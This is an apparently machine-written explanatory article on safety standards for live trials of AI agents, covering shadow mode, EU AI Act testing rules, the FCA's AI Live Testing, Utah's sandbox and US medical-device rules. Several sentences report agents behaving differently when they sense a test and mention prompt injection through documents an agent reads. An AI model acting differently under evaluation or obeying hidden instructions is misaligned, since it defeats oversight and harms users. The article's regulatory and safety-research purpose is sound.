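# Safety standards for live field trials of AI agents

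## What a live trial of an AI agent is

A live trial of an AI agent is a time-limited test of whether the agent is safe and useful when it works on real cases in a real setting, such as a clinic, a public road, airspace or a payment system. Such a trial can harm people, and it takes place before anyone has established that the agent is safe enough for ordinary use. Laws, sector rules and agreements between the parties therefore limit who may run a trial, on whom and for how long.

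An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, with some freedom over how it does so. Published definitions vary mainly in how much technology they specify. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can use tools and interact with its environment to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight". The *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent more concretely, as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding" software that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. That wording fits a software assistant better than a drone. The OECD's *What agentic AI is and does* uses a wider definition, which includes systems that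 act in physical environments as well as virtual ones.

Renewing a repeat prescription is a simple example of a task for an agent, and a pilot in Utah has given AI much the same task. A patient who takes a daily blood-pressure tablet asks for another three months' supply. The agent reads the patient's record, looks up the last blood test and checks for other medicines that might interact with the tablet. It then sends the renewal to the pharmacy, asks the patient a question, or passes the request to a clinician. A program that renews every prescription reviewed in the past twelve months would do a similar job, but it would not be an agent because its designers fixed each step in advance. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide for companies written with the consultancy Capgemini, makes the same distinction. It describes agents as suited to tasks where people can define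 success without specifying every step, and fully scripted workflows as automation.

### Test, shadow mode, trial and deployment

Before the prescription agent renews anything for a real patient, its developer will normally have tried it on invented or stored cases. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, June 2026) reports a laboratory test of this kind, which the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea ran together. They gave three agents 12 office and customer-service tasks, such as handling refunds and preparing for a new employee's arrival. A second language model played the user. Most of the tools were local imitations of real databases and mail systems, which kept the agents from doing anything irreversible in the outside world. None of the three agents was fully correct and fully safe across all the tasks, and they often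 finished a task but mishandled data while doing it.

In shadow mode, which is closer to field conditions, the agent runs on live data and its operators record its decisions without carrying them out. Medical researchers usually call this a "silent trial", which is confusing because nobody's treatment changes. In one British evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, hospital staff hid the AI's findings from radiologists and clinicians and reviewed the findings afterwards. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), a review led by the university's researchers found no clear guidelines for silent trials and large differences in how hospitals run them.

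Shadow mode also works less well for an agent than for an image classifier, which gives one answer per case. Once the agent's choice differs from the clinician's, evaluators can only guess how the rest of the case would have gone. Suppose the prescription agent would have asked the patient about dizziness. In shadow mode nobody asks, so nobody learns what the patient would have answered or what the agent would have done next.

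A live trial removes that limitation by letting the agent act. A human supervisor watches the agent during the trial and can override it. The supervisor may approve each renewal or only check a sample.

| | Cases | The agent's decisions | Who can come to harm | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Invented or stored | Take effect only in a simulation | Nobody, if the simulation is closed | When the test tasks run out |
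| Shadow mode | Real, as they arrive | Go into a log and no further | Hardly anyone, apart from risks to privacy | On a planned date |
| Live trial | Real | Take effect, with a supervisor watching | Patients and people around them | On a planned date, or earlier if a stopping rule applies |
| Ordinary deployment | Real | Take effect | Patients and people around them | No planned end |

A trial differs from deployment in its purpose and limits, though the two can look identical on any given day. A clinic that switches on a prescription agent "as a pilot", without a question to answer or a date for a decision, has deployed it. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulation that aims to gather reliable data and check that the system conforms to the law. Testing that meets the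 Act's conditions does not count as putting the system on the market or into service. The same article describes a testing plan that sets out objectives, methods, places, population, duration and monitoring.

The EU AI Act also separates laboratory testing from live trials. Article 2(8), reproduced in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A developer can therefore test the prescription agent on invented patients without falling under the Act, but the Act applies once testing moves to real patients. It is less clear whether the Act covers a shadow-mode run, which happens outside the laboratory but doesn't change any patient's care.

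### Why laboratory results do not settle safety in the field

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which an AI system's results on benchmarks (standardised tests) do not reliably predict its usefulness or risk in the real world. They note that some faults in agents, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use.

Unfamiliar cases are the best-documented cause. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that read kidney ultrasound images of infants at a Toronto children's hospital and predicted which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On images held back from its training set, the model scored 0.90 on AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen clear one. In shadow mode, on new patients, the score fell to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The main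 cause was the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and converting the new images raised the score to 0.85. The team had first suspected a change in the patients, because the new infants were younger and a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, but giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. After retraining, the model reached 0.91 on a further set of patients. This was an image classifier at a single hospital, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about agents. But the case shows that a small difference between laboratory and clinic can make a model fail, and an agent that reads records, messages and test results from several systems encounters many more such differences.

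An agent may also behave differently because it is being tested. Baek and colleagues saw some behaviour that suggested awareness of the simulation, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. A good laboratory score is weaker evidence if the agent would act differently outside the laboratory.

People change their behavior once an agent is in use. A clinician who has approved four hundred correct renewals reads the next one less carefully. This is called automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system without enough scrutiny. Patients may learn which answers get a renewal through without a call from the clinic. An attacker may hide instructions in a document that the agent will read, which is one of the attacks NIST asked developers about. Simulated users capture little of this behavior, and in the Singapore and Korea tests,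 the model playing the user sometimes reversed roles with the agent. Shadow mode captures none of it, because people cannot adapt to output they never see. *DEPLOYR*, an account of software for running models inside hospital record systems, argues that the final measure of a medical model is how its use affects patients or the hospital's work, and that predictive accuracy cannot substitute for measuring that effect.

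Some actions cannot be undone. The clinic can cancel a renewal in the minutes before the pharmacy fills it, and it can phone the patient the next day, but it cannot take back a tablet the patient has swallowed. In January 2026, NIST asked how far developers can yet reverse an agent's unwanted actions, in an enquiry limited to agents that make lasting changes outside themselves. The World Economic Forum advises companies to start with work in which errors have minor consequences and no lasting effect. Prescription renewal fits that description for some drugs but clearly not for others.

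Copies of the prescription agent at a hundred clinics will also tend to make the same mistake, because they all run on the same model. Suppose that clinicians make 100 harmful errors in 100,000 renewals, scattered over many doctors and many drugs. An agent could make the same number of errors, but all of them in the 100 patients who take one particular pair of medicines. A trial that happened to include none of those patients would record no errors. The World Economic Forum warns companies that one weakness in a shared model can spread to all their agents at once. There is little direct evidence from agents at work, and Bengio and colleagues say the evidence is also thin on correlated failures among agents that interact. The kidney model, however, shows on a small scale how one model can repeat a mistake. At the threshold that the Toronto team had set, it labelled all 523 kidneys in the first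 shadow run as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

### Who carries the risk, and what they get for it

A participant is someone who has agreed to take part in the trial, in this case by letting the agent handle their renewals. A bystander faces the trial's risks without having agreed to them. If the agent renews a sedative at too high a dose and the patient then drives, the other people on the road are bystanders. Patients outside the trial are also bystanders if their requests wait while staff sort out a mistake. The operator, meaning the clinic or company that runs the agent, risks money, reputation and legal liability, and the supervising clinician may risk a licence. An operator can insure against most of these losses and can call off the trial, but a bystander usually does not know that a trial is going on.

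The EU AI Act defines a "subject" of real-world testing as a person who participates in it, and the Act's consent rules apply to subjects. People who are affected by a test without participating, such as a driver in the lane next to a test vehicle, are not subjects. NIST did ask about people who are affected by an agent without using it, but its enquiry was about security practice rather than consent.

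A clinic accepts some of this risk in a trial because the alternatives also have drawbacks. If it refuses the agent for good, it keeps whatever errors and delays its present practice causes, and adopting the agent without field evidence would expose far more people to the risk. If the agent makes one harmful error per 1,000 renewals, a trial of 2,000 renewals would lead to about two such errors, while a national service that handled a million would lead to about a thousand before anyone had measured the rate.

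AI devices are often adopted in medicine without much field evidence. According to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues searched for studies of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared, and could link only 2.5 percent of them to a registered prospective trial. The figure covers AI devices in general, and a device without a registered trial may still have passed other tests. Most developers of AI agents also publish little about safety or evaluations, according to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 leading agents.

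Exposing people to risk to gain knowledge is fair only if the trial produces that knowledge. A trial too small or too badly recorded to answer its question puts people at risk for nothing. Even a well-run trial divides risk and benefit awkwardly, since participants and bystanders bear the risk and most of the benefit goes to later patients.

### Three things called a "standard"

A "safety standard" for a trial can mean any of three things. The first is binding law, such as the EU AI Act or a country's rules on who may prescribe medicine. An operator must obey it, and a public authority can punish a breach.

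A technical standard is a document in which a standards body sets out an agreed way of doing something. One example is ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. Following a standard is voluntary, although a law or a contract can give it more weight. The AI Act refers to "harmonised standards", which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law, but it can also prove compliance in another way.

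The terms agreed for one trial are the narrowest of the three and often the most exact. In the AI Act's "sandbox plan", for example, a provider and a public authority agree on the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods for testing inside a regulator's programme. For the prescription agent, such terms might list the permitted drugs, cap the number of patients and name the clinician who reviews each renewal. They bind only the parties to that trial. A claim that an agent "met the safety standard" means little unless the reader knows which of the three it refers to.

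### The terms of comparison

Whether the prescription agent is safe enough depends partly on how well clinics renew prescriptions now. The reference practice is the existing way of doing the task, and the baseline is its measured safety record. Exposure is the amount of real activity in which harm could occur, such as the number of renewals for this agent or miles for a driverless car. The risk limit is the highest probability or amount of harm that the people responsible for the trial will accept.

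Suppose, for illustration, that the baseline is 4 harmful renewals per 10,000 and the trial's exposure will be 5,000 renewals. The expected number of harmful renewals under the reference practice is then 5,000 × 4/10,000 = 2. No finite trial can prove that the agent's rate exactly equals the baseline, so the planners choose a non-inferiority margin, which is how much worse than the reference practice the agent may be and still count as no worse. With a margin of 2 per 10,000, the agent would have to show a rate below 6 per 10,000. At a rate of 6 per 10,000, the expected number of harmful renewals during the trial is 3, and the planners must decide whether that is within their risk limit. They also need a stopping rule, a condition fixed beforehand that pauses or ends the trial. A cautious rule would halt all renewals after any harmful error until a clinician had found the cause.

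These calculations require a baseline error rate, which sometimes doesn't exist. A clinic may never have counted its harmful renewals, or the agent may do something that no clinic does, such as rereading every patient's record each night and adjusting doses between appointments. Planners then cannot derive a margin from existing errors and must justify a risk limit on other grounds. Anyone who proposes or approves a trial therefore has three questions to answer: what rules apply to it, what to compare the agent with, and what risk is acceptable when there is no comparison.

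## Laws and regulators' programmes that allow live trials

The EU AI Act has rules specifically for live trials of AI. In the UK and most of the United States, the law that already governs an activity also governs trials of AI agents doing it. A regulator may offer advice, and Utah can agree to relax some rules. The rules that apply depend mainly on the country, the task and the product the agent is part of, and much less on how freely the agent acts.

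### Which trials the EU AI Act covers

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act keeps live trials within the Act's scope, and Article 60 sets the detailed conditions for them. These conditions apply only to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies by use or by product law. Annex III lists the uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. Annex I lists the EU product laws. Its Section A includes the law on medical devices, and Section B includes the laws on vehicles and aircraft.

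A system under Section A is high-risk if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and if the product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The prescription agent would probably qualify, because software that decides on a patient's treatment usually counts as a medical device. An agent that only booked appointments probably would not. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending regulation (2026/1744) in force since 27 July 2026, narrowed the term "safety component" to exclude systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or service efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health or safety.

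The Omnibus also extended Article 60, which had covered only the uses in Annex III, to Section A products. The article can now cover medical agents, but their developers must still follow the separate rules on testing medical devices and obtain any ethical review that national law requires.

### The conditions in Article 60

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows the current procedure for a developer who wants to test the prescription agent in clinics in one EU country. The developer writes a real-world testing plan and sends it to the country's market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces product rules. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the Act treats the plan and the trial as approved, so the trial can begin without any official having read the plan. The exception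 is countries whose laws do not recognise approval by silence, where the developer must wait for a decision.

The developer then registers the trial in an EU database under a single identification number. Trials of police, migration and border-control systems go into a non-public part of the database. A developer from outside the EU must also appoint a legal representative in the EU.

A trial may last only as long as its objectives require, and no more than six months. The developer can add up to six months by notifying the authority beforehand and explaining the need. The limit protects participants but restricts what a trial can find out. If a group of clinics handles 1,000 renewals a month and 4 in 10,000 are harmful, six months would produce two or three harmful renewals, too few to estimate the rate precisely.

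Article 61 requires participants to give informed consent. The developer must tell them the trial's nature, objectives, conditions and expected duration, and how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. It must also explain that they can refuse or withdraw at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged. The list includes "possible inconvenience" but, strangely, does not list the risk of injury separately, even though a trial could give someone the wrong medicine. Participants who withdraw can have their personal data deleted, but withdrawal does not undo what the agent has already done. Police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

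The developer and the clinic must both supervise the trial through people with suitable qualifications, training and authority, and must sign an agreement that divides responsibilities between them. The Act does not specify how many cases one supervisor may watch, or whether the supervisor must approve each action before it takes effect.

Reversibility is the hardest condition for agents to meet. Article 60 allows a trial only if people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's "predictions, recommendations or decisions". A recruiter can easily ignore an AI system's ranking of job applicants, but nobody can reverse a prescription renewal once the patient has taken the tablets. On a strict reading, the clinic would need to delay every renewal or have a clinician approve it. On a looser reading, it is enough that someone can cancel the prescription, even after the patient has taken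 the tablets, because the article refers to decisions and not to their consequences. Which reading applies matters a great deal for agents that send money, delete files or control machines.

The developer must report any serious incident to the authority. It must also reduce the danger immediately or, failing that, suspend or end the trial. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A wrong dose that a pharmacist notices in time would probably not count, so an authority could remain unaware of a long series of near-misses, although it can make unannounced inspections. The developer is liable for any damage under ordinary liability law, even if the plan was approved.

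### Vehicles, aircraft and machinery

Products in Section B follow their own sector laws, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them. The Omnibus added Article 60a so that countries can allow live trials of high-risk AI in these products too. The Omnibus also moved machinery from Section A to Section B, so the article now covers high-risk AI in industrial robots as well as in cars and aircraft.

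Under Article 60a, a country must adopt a framework for such trials and notify the European Commission before it can allow any. Within that framework, the developer and the responsible authority must agree on a testing plan, and the article has no provision for treating the authority's silence as approval. Most of Article 60's other conditions also apply, including consent, qualified supervision, the time limit and incident reporting.

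The reversibility condition does not carry over to Article 60a. The Omnibus does not explain why, but a likely reason is that nobody can reverse a decision to brake a car or turn an aircraft. The most a supervisor can do in such a trial is take control in time to prevent harm. Article 60a instead requires each country's framework to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but does not define that level. Registration in the EU database does not carry over either, so outsiders may find it harder to learn that a trial is taking place.

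Trials under Article 60a must also comply with the sector's own law, but the sector's requirements do not affect the article's application "to the extent necessary to enable the testing". It is unclear how far a developer could rely on that wording to depart from an aviation or vehicle rule.

### Sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of new products for a limited time. Article 57 of the AI Act requires each EU country to have at least one AI sandbox in operation. The Omnibus moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027.

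A sandbox may include live trials, for which Article 58 requires the authority and the developer to agree on specific terms and safeguards. The authority can suspend a trial, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce. A developer that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaches of the AI Act. If the authorities responsible for other laws took an active part and gave guidance, the developer is also protected from fines under those laws. Anyone the agent harms, such as an injured patient, can still sue for compensation.

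Article 59 also allows developers to reuse personal data collected for other purposes, if they are building AI that serves a substantial public interest in areas such as health or transport. This is of limited use for live trials, because the processing must not lead to measures or decisions that affect the people whose data it is. The developer of the prescription agent could use this permission to train the agent on old records, or perhaps to run it in shadow mode, but would need a different legal basis before the agent could act on those patients' requests.

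The Omnibus also allows the Commission's AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox, mainly for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. A company that trains its own language model and builds an office assistant on it could apply. Agents in medical devices and other Annex I products are outside the AI Office's remit.

Common rules for national sandboxes have been slow to arrive. In March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, commented on a draft of common rules for setting up, running and supervising every AI sandbox under Article 57 (EDPS, 2026). In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) reported that the Commission had not yet adopted any such rules. It also warned that countries may fund their sandboxes unequally and that developers might choose the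 less strict ones.

| | Article 60 | Article 60a | National sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents | High-risk uses in Annex III and high-risk AI in Section A products | High-risk AI in Section B products | Any that the authority admits, with limits for Section B products |
| Approval | From the authority, or by 30 days' silence where national law allows it | The authority must agree the plan | The authority must agree the plan |
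| Longest trial | Six months, plus six | Six months, plus six | A period suited to the project, which the authority may extend |
| Reversible decisions | Required | Not required by the article | Depends on the agreed terms |
| Protection from fines | None | None | Yes, for developers that keep to the plan and guidance |
| Available | Since August 2026 | Where a country has adopted a framework | By August 2027 at the latest |

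### What applies in late 2026

According to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*, Article 60 became applicable on 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed the general requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight, until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products in Annex I. A developer who runs a trial under Article 60 before those dates is therefore testing an agent against requirements that do not yet apply to it.

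The postponement also covers the part of the Act that classifies systems as high-risk. Article 60 is therefore in force before the classification it depends on, which leaves some doubt about how firmly an authority could enforce it in the meantime. The European Union said it delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. The lack of an authority also affects trials, because a developer cannot submit a testing plan until one is set up.

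### Agents outside the high-risk categories

Many software agents are not high-risk under the Act. An agent that answers customers' emails, orders office supplies, books travel or changes a company's software is usually not covered by Annex III or part of a regulated product. Even a system whose use is listed in the annex can avoid the high-risk classification if its provider documents that it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

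Article 60 does not apply to trials of these agents, so the developer needs no testing plan, registration or Article 61 consent, and the trial has no six-month limit. These agents can still do serious damage. For example, a coding agent with access to a hospital's servers could delete appointment records, even though nobody built it for medical use. General law still applies, including data protection, consumer protection and liability, as do the AI Act's prohibitions, but none of these requires the developer to decide in advance when to stop the trial.

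Sandboxes are open to AI systems outside the high-risk categories, so developers of those systems can apply for supervision. The Omnibus mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of technology codes that assessment bodies use to state which systems they are competent to assess. The code imposes no duties on the developers of agents.

### AI Live Testing in the UK

The UK has no equivalent of Article 60. The best-developed British programme for live trials is AI Live Testing, run by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms. The FCA proposed it in April 2025 and received 67 responses. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), firms reported that AI projects often worked in demonstrations but stalled afterwards, partly because firms were unsure about the rules.

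The FCA's programme is for AI that is nearly ready for use, and the regulator directs firms at an earlier stage to its Supercharged Sandbox. *Live Updates*, a website that tracks regulatory notices, describes a three-phase process in which applicants document the model, its risks, governance, human oversight, evaluation and controls. This summary is second-hand, and the FCA's terms of reference are the authoritative source for the entry requirements. Advai, a London company, provides the technical support.

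The first cohort began work in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. According to the FCA (2026), eight firms joined the second cohort in April 2026, including Barclays, Experian, UBS and the payments company GoCardless. Their projects included money-laundering checks, investment support and payments through AI agents. Bloomberg's *Barclays, Lloyds, UBS Among Banks Picked by UK FCA for AI Tests* (2026) reports that the tests involve real customers in a controlled live market, and that the first cohort tested for about six months.

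GoCardless has published the fullest account of a payment trial. Its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a chat window in which an AI agent answers questions about a charity and sets up a Direct Debit, a standing permission to collect money from a bank account. The donor then authorises the payment at a checkout inside the chat. In September 2026 the company began using the agent with Trussell, a British food-bank charity. It added one-off payments in October, and in November GoCardless (2026) announced it had completed the programme.

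In this trial a person approves every payment arrangement before any money moves, and a donor can cancel a Direct Debit at any time. These safeguards are sensible for a first trial, but they mean it provides little evidence about agents that spend on their own within limits the customer has set. Those agents fit current law worst. GoCardless' *The government has a clear action plan for agentic commerce* (2026) cites the Mills Review, an inquiry for the FCA into AI in consumer finance, which found that payment rules assume a human approves each transaction. The Treasury plans to consult on rules for identifying agents and on who pays for their mistakes.

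GoCardless, which sells the service, concludes that the trial confirmed its view that bank-to-bank payments suit AI agents. But its accounts of the trial do not report how many payments the agent handled, how often it made mistakes or how it compared with an ordinary online checkout. The FCA's evaluation report, due in the first quarter of 2027, may provide an independent assessment.

On 19 October 2026, the FCA released a separate publication on good practice. It contains 20 short case studies, based partly on AI Live Testing, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026), one recurring fault was that some firms put AI tools into use before deciding who was accountable for them, and then had no clear way to raise problems.

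AI Live Testing offers firms advice and technical help, but the FCA's account of it describes no waiver of the rules. The FCA applies its existing rules to AI, so a participating firm must still meet the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm to customers, and the firm's senior managers remain accountable. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that a company may also need authorisation if its agent makes payments, arranges credit or gives financial advice, even if the company calls itself a technology provider.

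The FCA intends to require firms to include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reports, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). This would reveal problems that the EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out.

The programme reaches only a small part of the industry, with 15 places across its two cohorts. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80 percent had already deployed AI agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The sample does not represent the whole sector, but it suggests that most AI agents in finance were deployed without going through AI Live Testing.

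### Agreements that relax the rules

Utah has gone further than the FCA by giving a state office the power to relax rules for individual companies. The state's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, passed in 2024, created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and a testing programme called the Learning Laboratory. The office can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a participant. The agreement can reduce fines, allow time to correct a breach before any penalty, specify when the company must compensate users, and include terms tailored to the technology. As enacted, the law limited an agreement to 12 months, with one 12-month extension.

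Utah could agree to enforce its rules more lightly during a test only if the company showed that it had the expertise and money to run the test responsibly, that the likely benefits to consumers could outweigh the risks of lighter enforcement, and that it had a plan to monitor and reduce those risks. The test also had to be suitably limited in scale and duration. Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals runs under such an agreement. The state can relax only its own rules, so federal law on medicines and medical devices still applies.

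The British government proposed a similar power for the whole economy in October 2025. Its AI Growth Lab would temporarily change or suspend particular rules for supervised trials, and would stop a trial if a company broke its terms or the risk became unacceptable. In the US, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let companies apply through the White House's science office for renewable two-year waivers of federal rules. Neither proposal protects a developer until Parliament or Congress gives it legal force.

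### Voluntary standards for agents

Voluntary standards apply across sectors, including to agents outside the AI Act's high-risk categories, but they give only general advice about live trials. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, recommends testing AI systems before deployment and regularly while they operate. It does not set out a procedure for a trial with real patients or customers.

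Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, addresses the problem more directly. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data, decide when a person must approve an action, and introduce agents gradually while monitoring them. For example, a clinic could at first let the prescription agent renew only a few low-risk drugs. The framework leaves the clinic to decide how many successful renewals would justify adding more drugs.

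ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, requires an organisation to define its own criteria for acceptable risk and to follow a documented process. A certificate is evidence that a company manages its AI systematically, but not that a particular agent is safe enough to try on the public.

### Whether any of them sets a numerical risk limit

None of these laws, programmes and standards sets a maximum acceptable probability or amount of harm for a live trial. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, which could support a numerical limit, but the figures in Article 60 are time limits of 30 days for the authority's answer and six months for the trial. NIST's framework states that it does not prescribe a level of risk tolerance.

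In 2025, firms asked the FCA whether 90 percent accuracy was enough or whether they needed 95 percent, and whether an AI system should match human performance or clearly exceed it. The FCA published these questions in a summary of the responses, without giving its own view. In its good-practice publication of October 2026, the FCA expects each firm to set its own clear "risk appetite".

Article 60 sets no maximum rate of harmful errors. A single limit would be too strict for donations or too lax for prescriptions, where errors are far more serious. But without a limit, one developer's plan could tolerate 5 harmful prescription renewals in 10,000 and another's could tolerate 50, and both could satisfy the rules. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, both trials may go ahead.

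## Trial rules in medicine, on roads and in air traffic

Medicine, road transport and air traffic control each have their own rules for testing something new on the public, which developers must satisfy in addition to any general AI law. None sets a single maximum error rate for all trials, but most require someone to argue in advance that the risks are acceptable. The sectors differ in who checks that argument and whose safety it must cover.

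### The safety case

Road and air transport often use a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of an assurance case, a broader category that includes safety cases. An assurance case starts from one main claim and a description of where and how the system will operate. Smaller claims support the main one, and evidence supports each smaller claim. The developer also writes down the assumptions on which the evidence depends.

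Suppose a company wants to test a driverless delivery van on twelve streets, in daylight, with a test driver on board. Its main claim is that the test poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on those streets. Two of the smaller claims supporting it might be that the van stops for pedestrians and that the driver can take over in time when it doesn't. For the second claim, the company could measure on a test track how quickly its drivers brake after a sudden fault. Those measurements support the claim only if drivers are as alert in their third hour on the road as they were on the track. A reviewer who doubts this can demand shorter shifts, or new measurements from late in a shift, without rejecting the rest of the case.

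Safety cases suit AI agents because nobody has a complete list of tests that would prove an agent safe. The developer can instead explain why its own tests are enough for the intended use. However, the developer wants the permit and chooses the claims, so the document will omit any hazard its engineers didn't think of. A software update can also make the evidence out of date.

UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, is meant to reduce these weaknesses. It lists topics that a safety case should cover and common mistakes in making the case. It also calls for an independent assessment, but sets no pass mark for safety. The standard mainly covers products that operate without a human supervisor, so it fits a driverless service better than an early test with a driver on board.

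### When a medical agent counts as a device

In the United States, the rules for a medical trial depend first on whether the agent is a medical device. The legal test is what its maker intends it to do. Software for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease is generally a device, but Congress excluded several kinds in 2016. One exclusion covers administrative support, such as scheduling and billing. Another covers some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, if they can review the reasons themselves and need not rely mainly on the software.

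The prescription agent fits neither exclusion if it sends renewals to the pharmacy by itself. A version that drafted each renewal and showed a clinician its reasons might fit the second exclusion. The same model could therefore be part of a device in one product but not in another.

An agent that only books appointments would normally count as administrative software, so its developer would not need to file a device application or report to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on a device trial. The trial may not need ethics review either. The FDA's ethics rules apply to studies of products it regulates, and a separate federal rule mainly covers research with federal funding. A hospital can also describe the project as service improvement rather than research. But a booking agent can still injure people. If it offers someone with new chest pain an appointment in three weeks, the delay could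 be fatal.

### Ethics review and the device exemption

An agent that is a medical device normally needs an "investigational device exemption" before a developer can test it on patients. The exemption allows a company to supply an unapproved device. *Investigational Device Exemptions* (eCFR, 1980), the US regulation, provides two main routes to an exemption as of July 2026.

For a "significant risk" device, the developer needs approval from both the FDA and an institutional review board, a committee that reviews the ethics of research. For other devices, the developer needs approval only from the board. The law then treats the trial as already having an exemption if the developer also obtains informed consent, labels the device as investigational, monitors the trial and keeps records. The FDA can still demand a full application.

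A device poses a significant risk if it has the potential for serious risk to a participant's health, safety or welfare. The regulation lists implants, life-supporting devices, devices of substantial importance in diagnosing or treating disease, and any other device with the same potential. The definition does not mention probability, so a developer cannot avoid this classification just by showing that a fatal error would be rare.

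The review board must consider the proposed use as well as the device, according to guidance from Michigan State University. For the prescription agent, the risk category would probably depend on which drugs it could renew. An agent that renewed only a hay-fever spray might count as non-significant risk, while one that renewed blood thinners probably would not. Stanford University's *Medical devices* warns that "non-significant risk" is different from "minimal risk", a separate category in research ethics.

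A full application includes a report of earlier studies, the consent forms and an investigational plan. The plan must contain a protocol, an analysis showing that the protocol is scientifically sound, and a description of the increased risks to participants. During the trial, the developer may not advertise the device, claim that it is safe or effective, or charge more than is needed to recover costs. These limits stop a company from selling a product under the name of a trial.

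Some diagnostic devices are exempt, but only if the test is non-invasive and clinicians confirm the diagnosis by another established method. An image-reading system in shadow mode might qualify, but the prescription agent would not, because it acts on a patient's treatment.

### Running and reporting a medical trial

Good clinical practice is the international standard for running trials ethically and producing reliable data. The version for medicines, ICH E6(R3), dates from January 2025. Under it, the organisation responsible for a trial focuses its checks on what matters most for participants' safety and reliable results. ISO 14155 is the equivalent for medical devices, which makes it more relevant to AI agents. It covers the trial plan, the duties of investigators, monitoring and the reporting of harm.

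Two guidelines deal specifically with AI. SPIRIT-AI, published in 2020, lists what a trial protocol should contain, including the version of the AI system, how staff should handle poor-quality input, how people will use the output and how researchers will analyse errors. DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers reports of small early studies in live clinics, particularly how clinicians work with the system. Both are reporting guidelines, so a trial can follow them and still be dangerous. DECIDE-AI is for systems that support a clinician's decisions, and an agent that completes a task by itself raises further questions, such as which actions it took and whether anyone could have stopped them.

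In a US device trial, investigators must report an "unanticipated adverse device effect" to the developer and the review board within ten working days of learning of it. The developer then has ten working days to report the results of its evaluation to the FDA, the review boards and the other investigators. The term covers serious harm whose nature, severity or frequency the trial plan did not identify. If the plan for the prescription agent had predicted a certain number of serious overdoses, an overdose within that number might not need this urgent report. ISO 14155 also covers device faults that could have led to serious harm but did not.

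Utah's trial of prescription renewals shows how much these requirements can add. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that Doctronic's AI agent may renew 192 drugs for conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients, and the agent refers complex cases to clinicians. But there was little evidence of its performance before launch, and there are no plans to evaluate it independently or publish the company's own results. Doctronic's terms of service also disclaim liability. The agent's function seems to make it a medical device, and under a full device exemption the company would have had to show that its study was scientifically sound.

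### Testing permits in California

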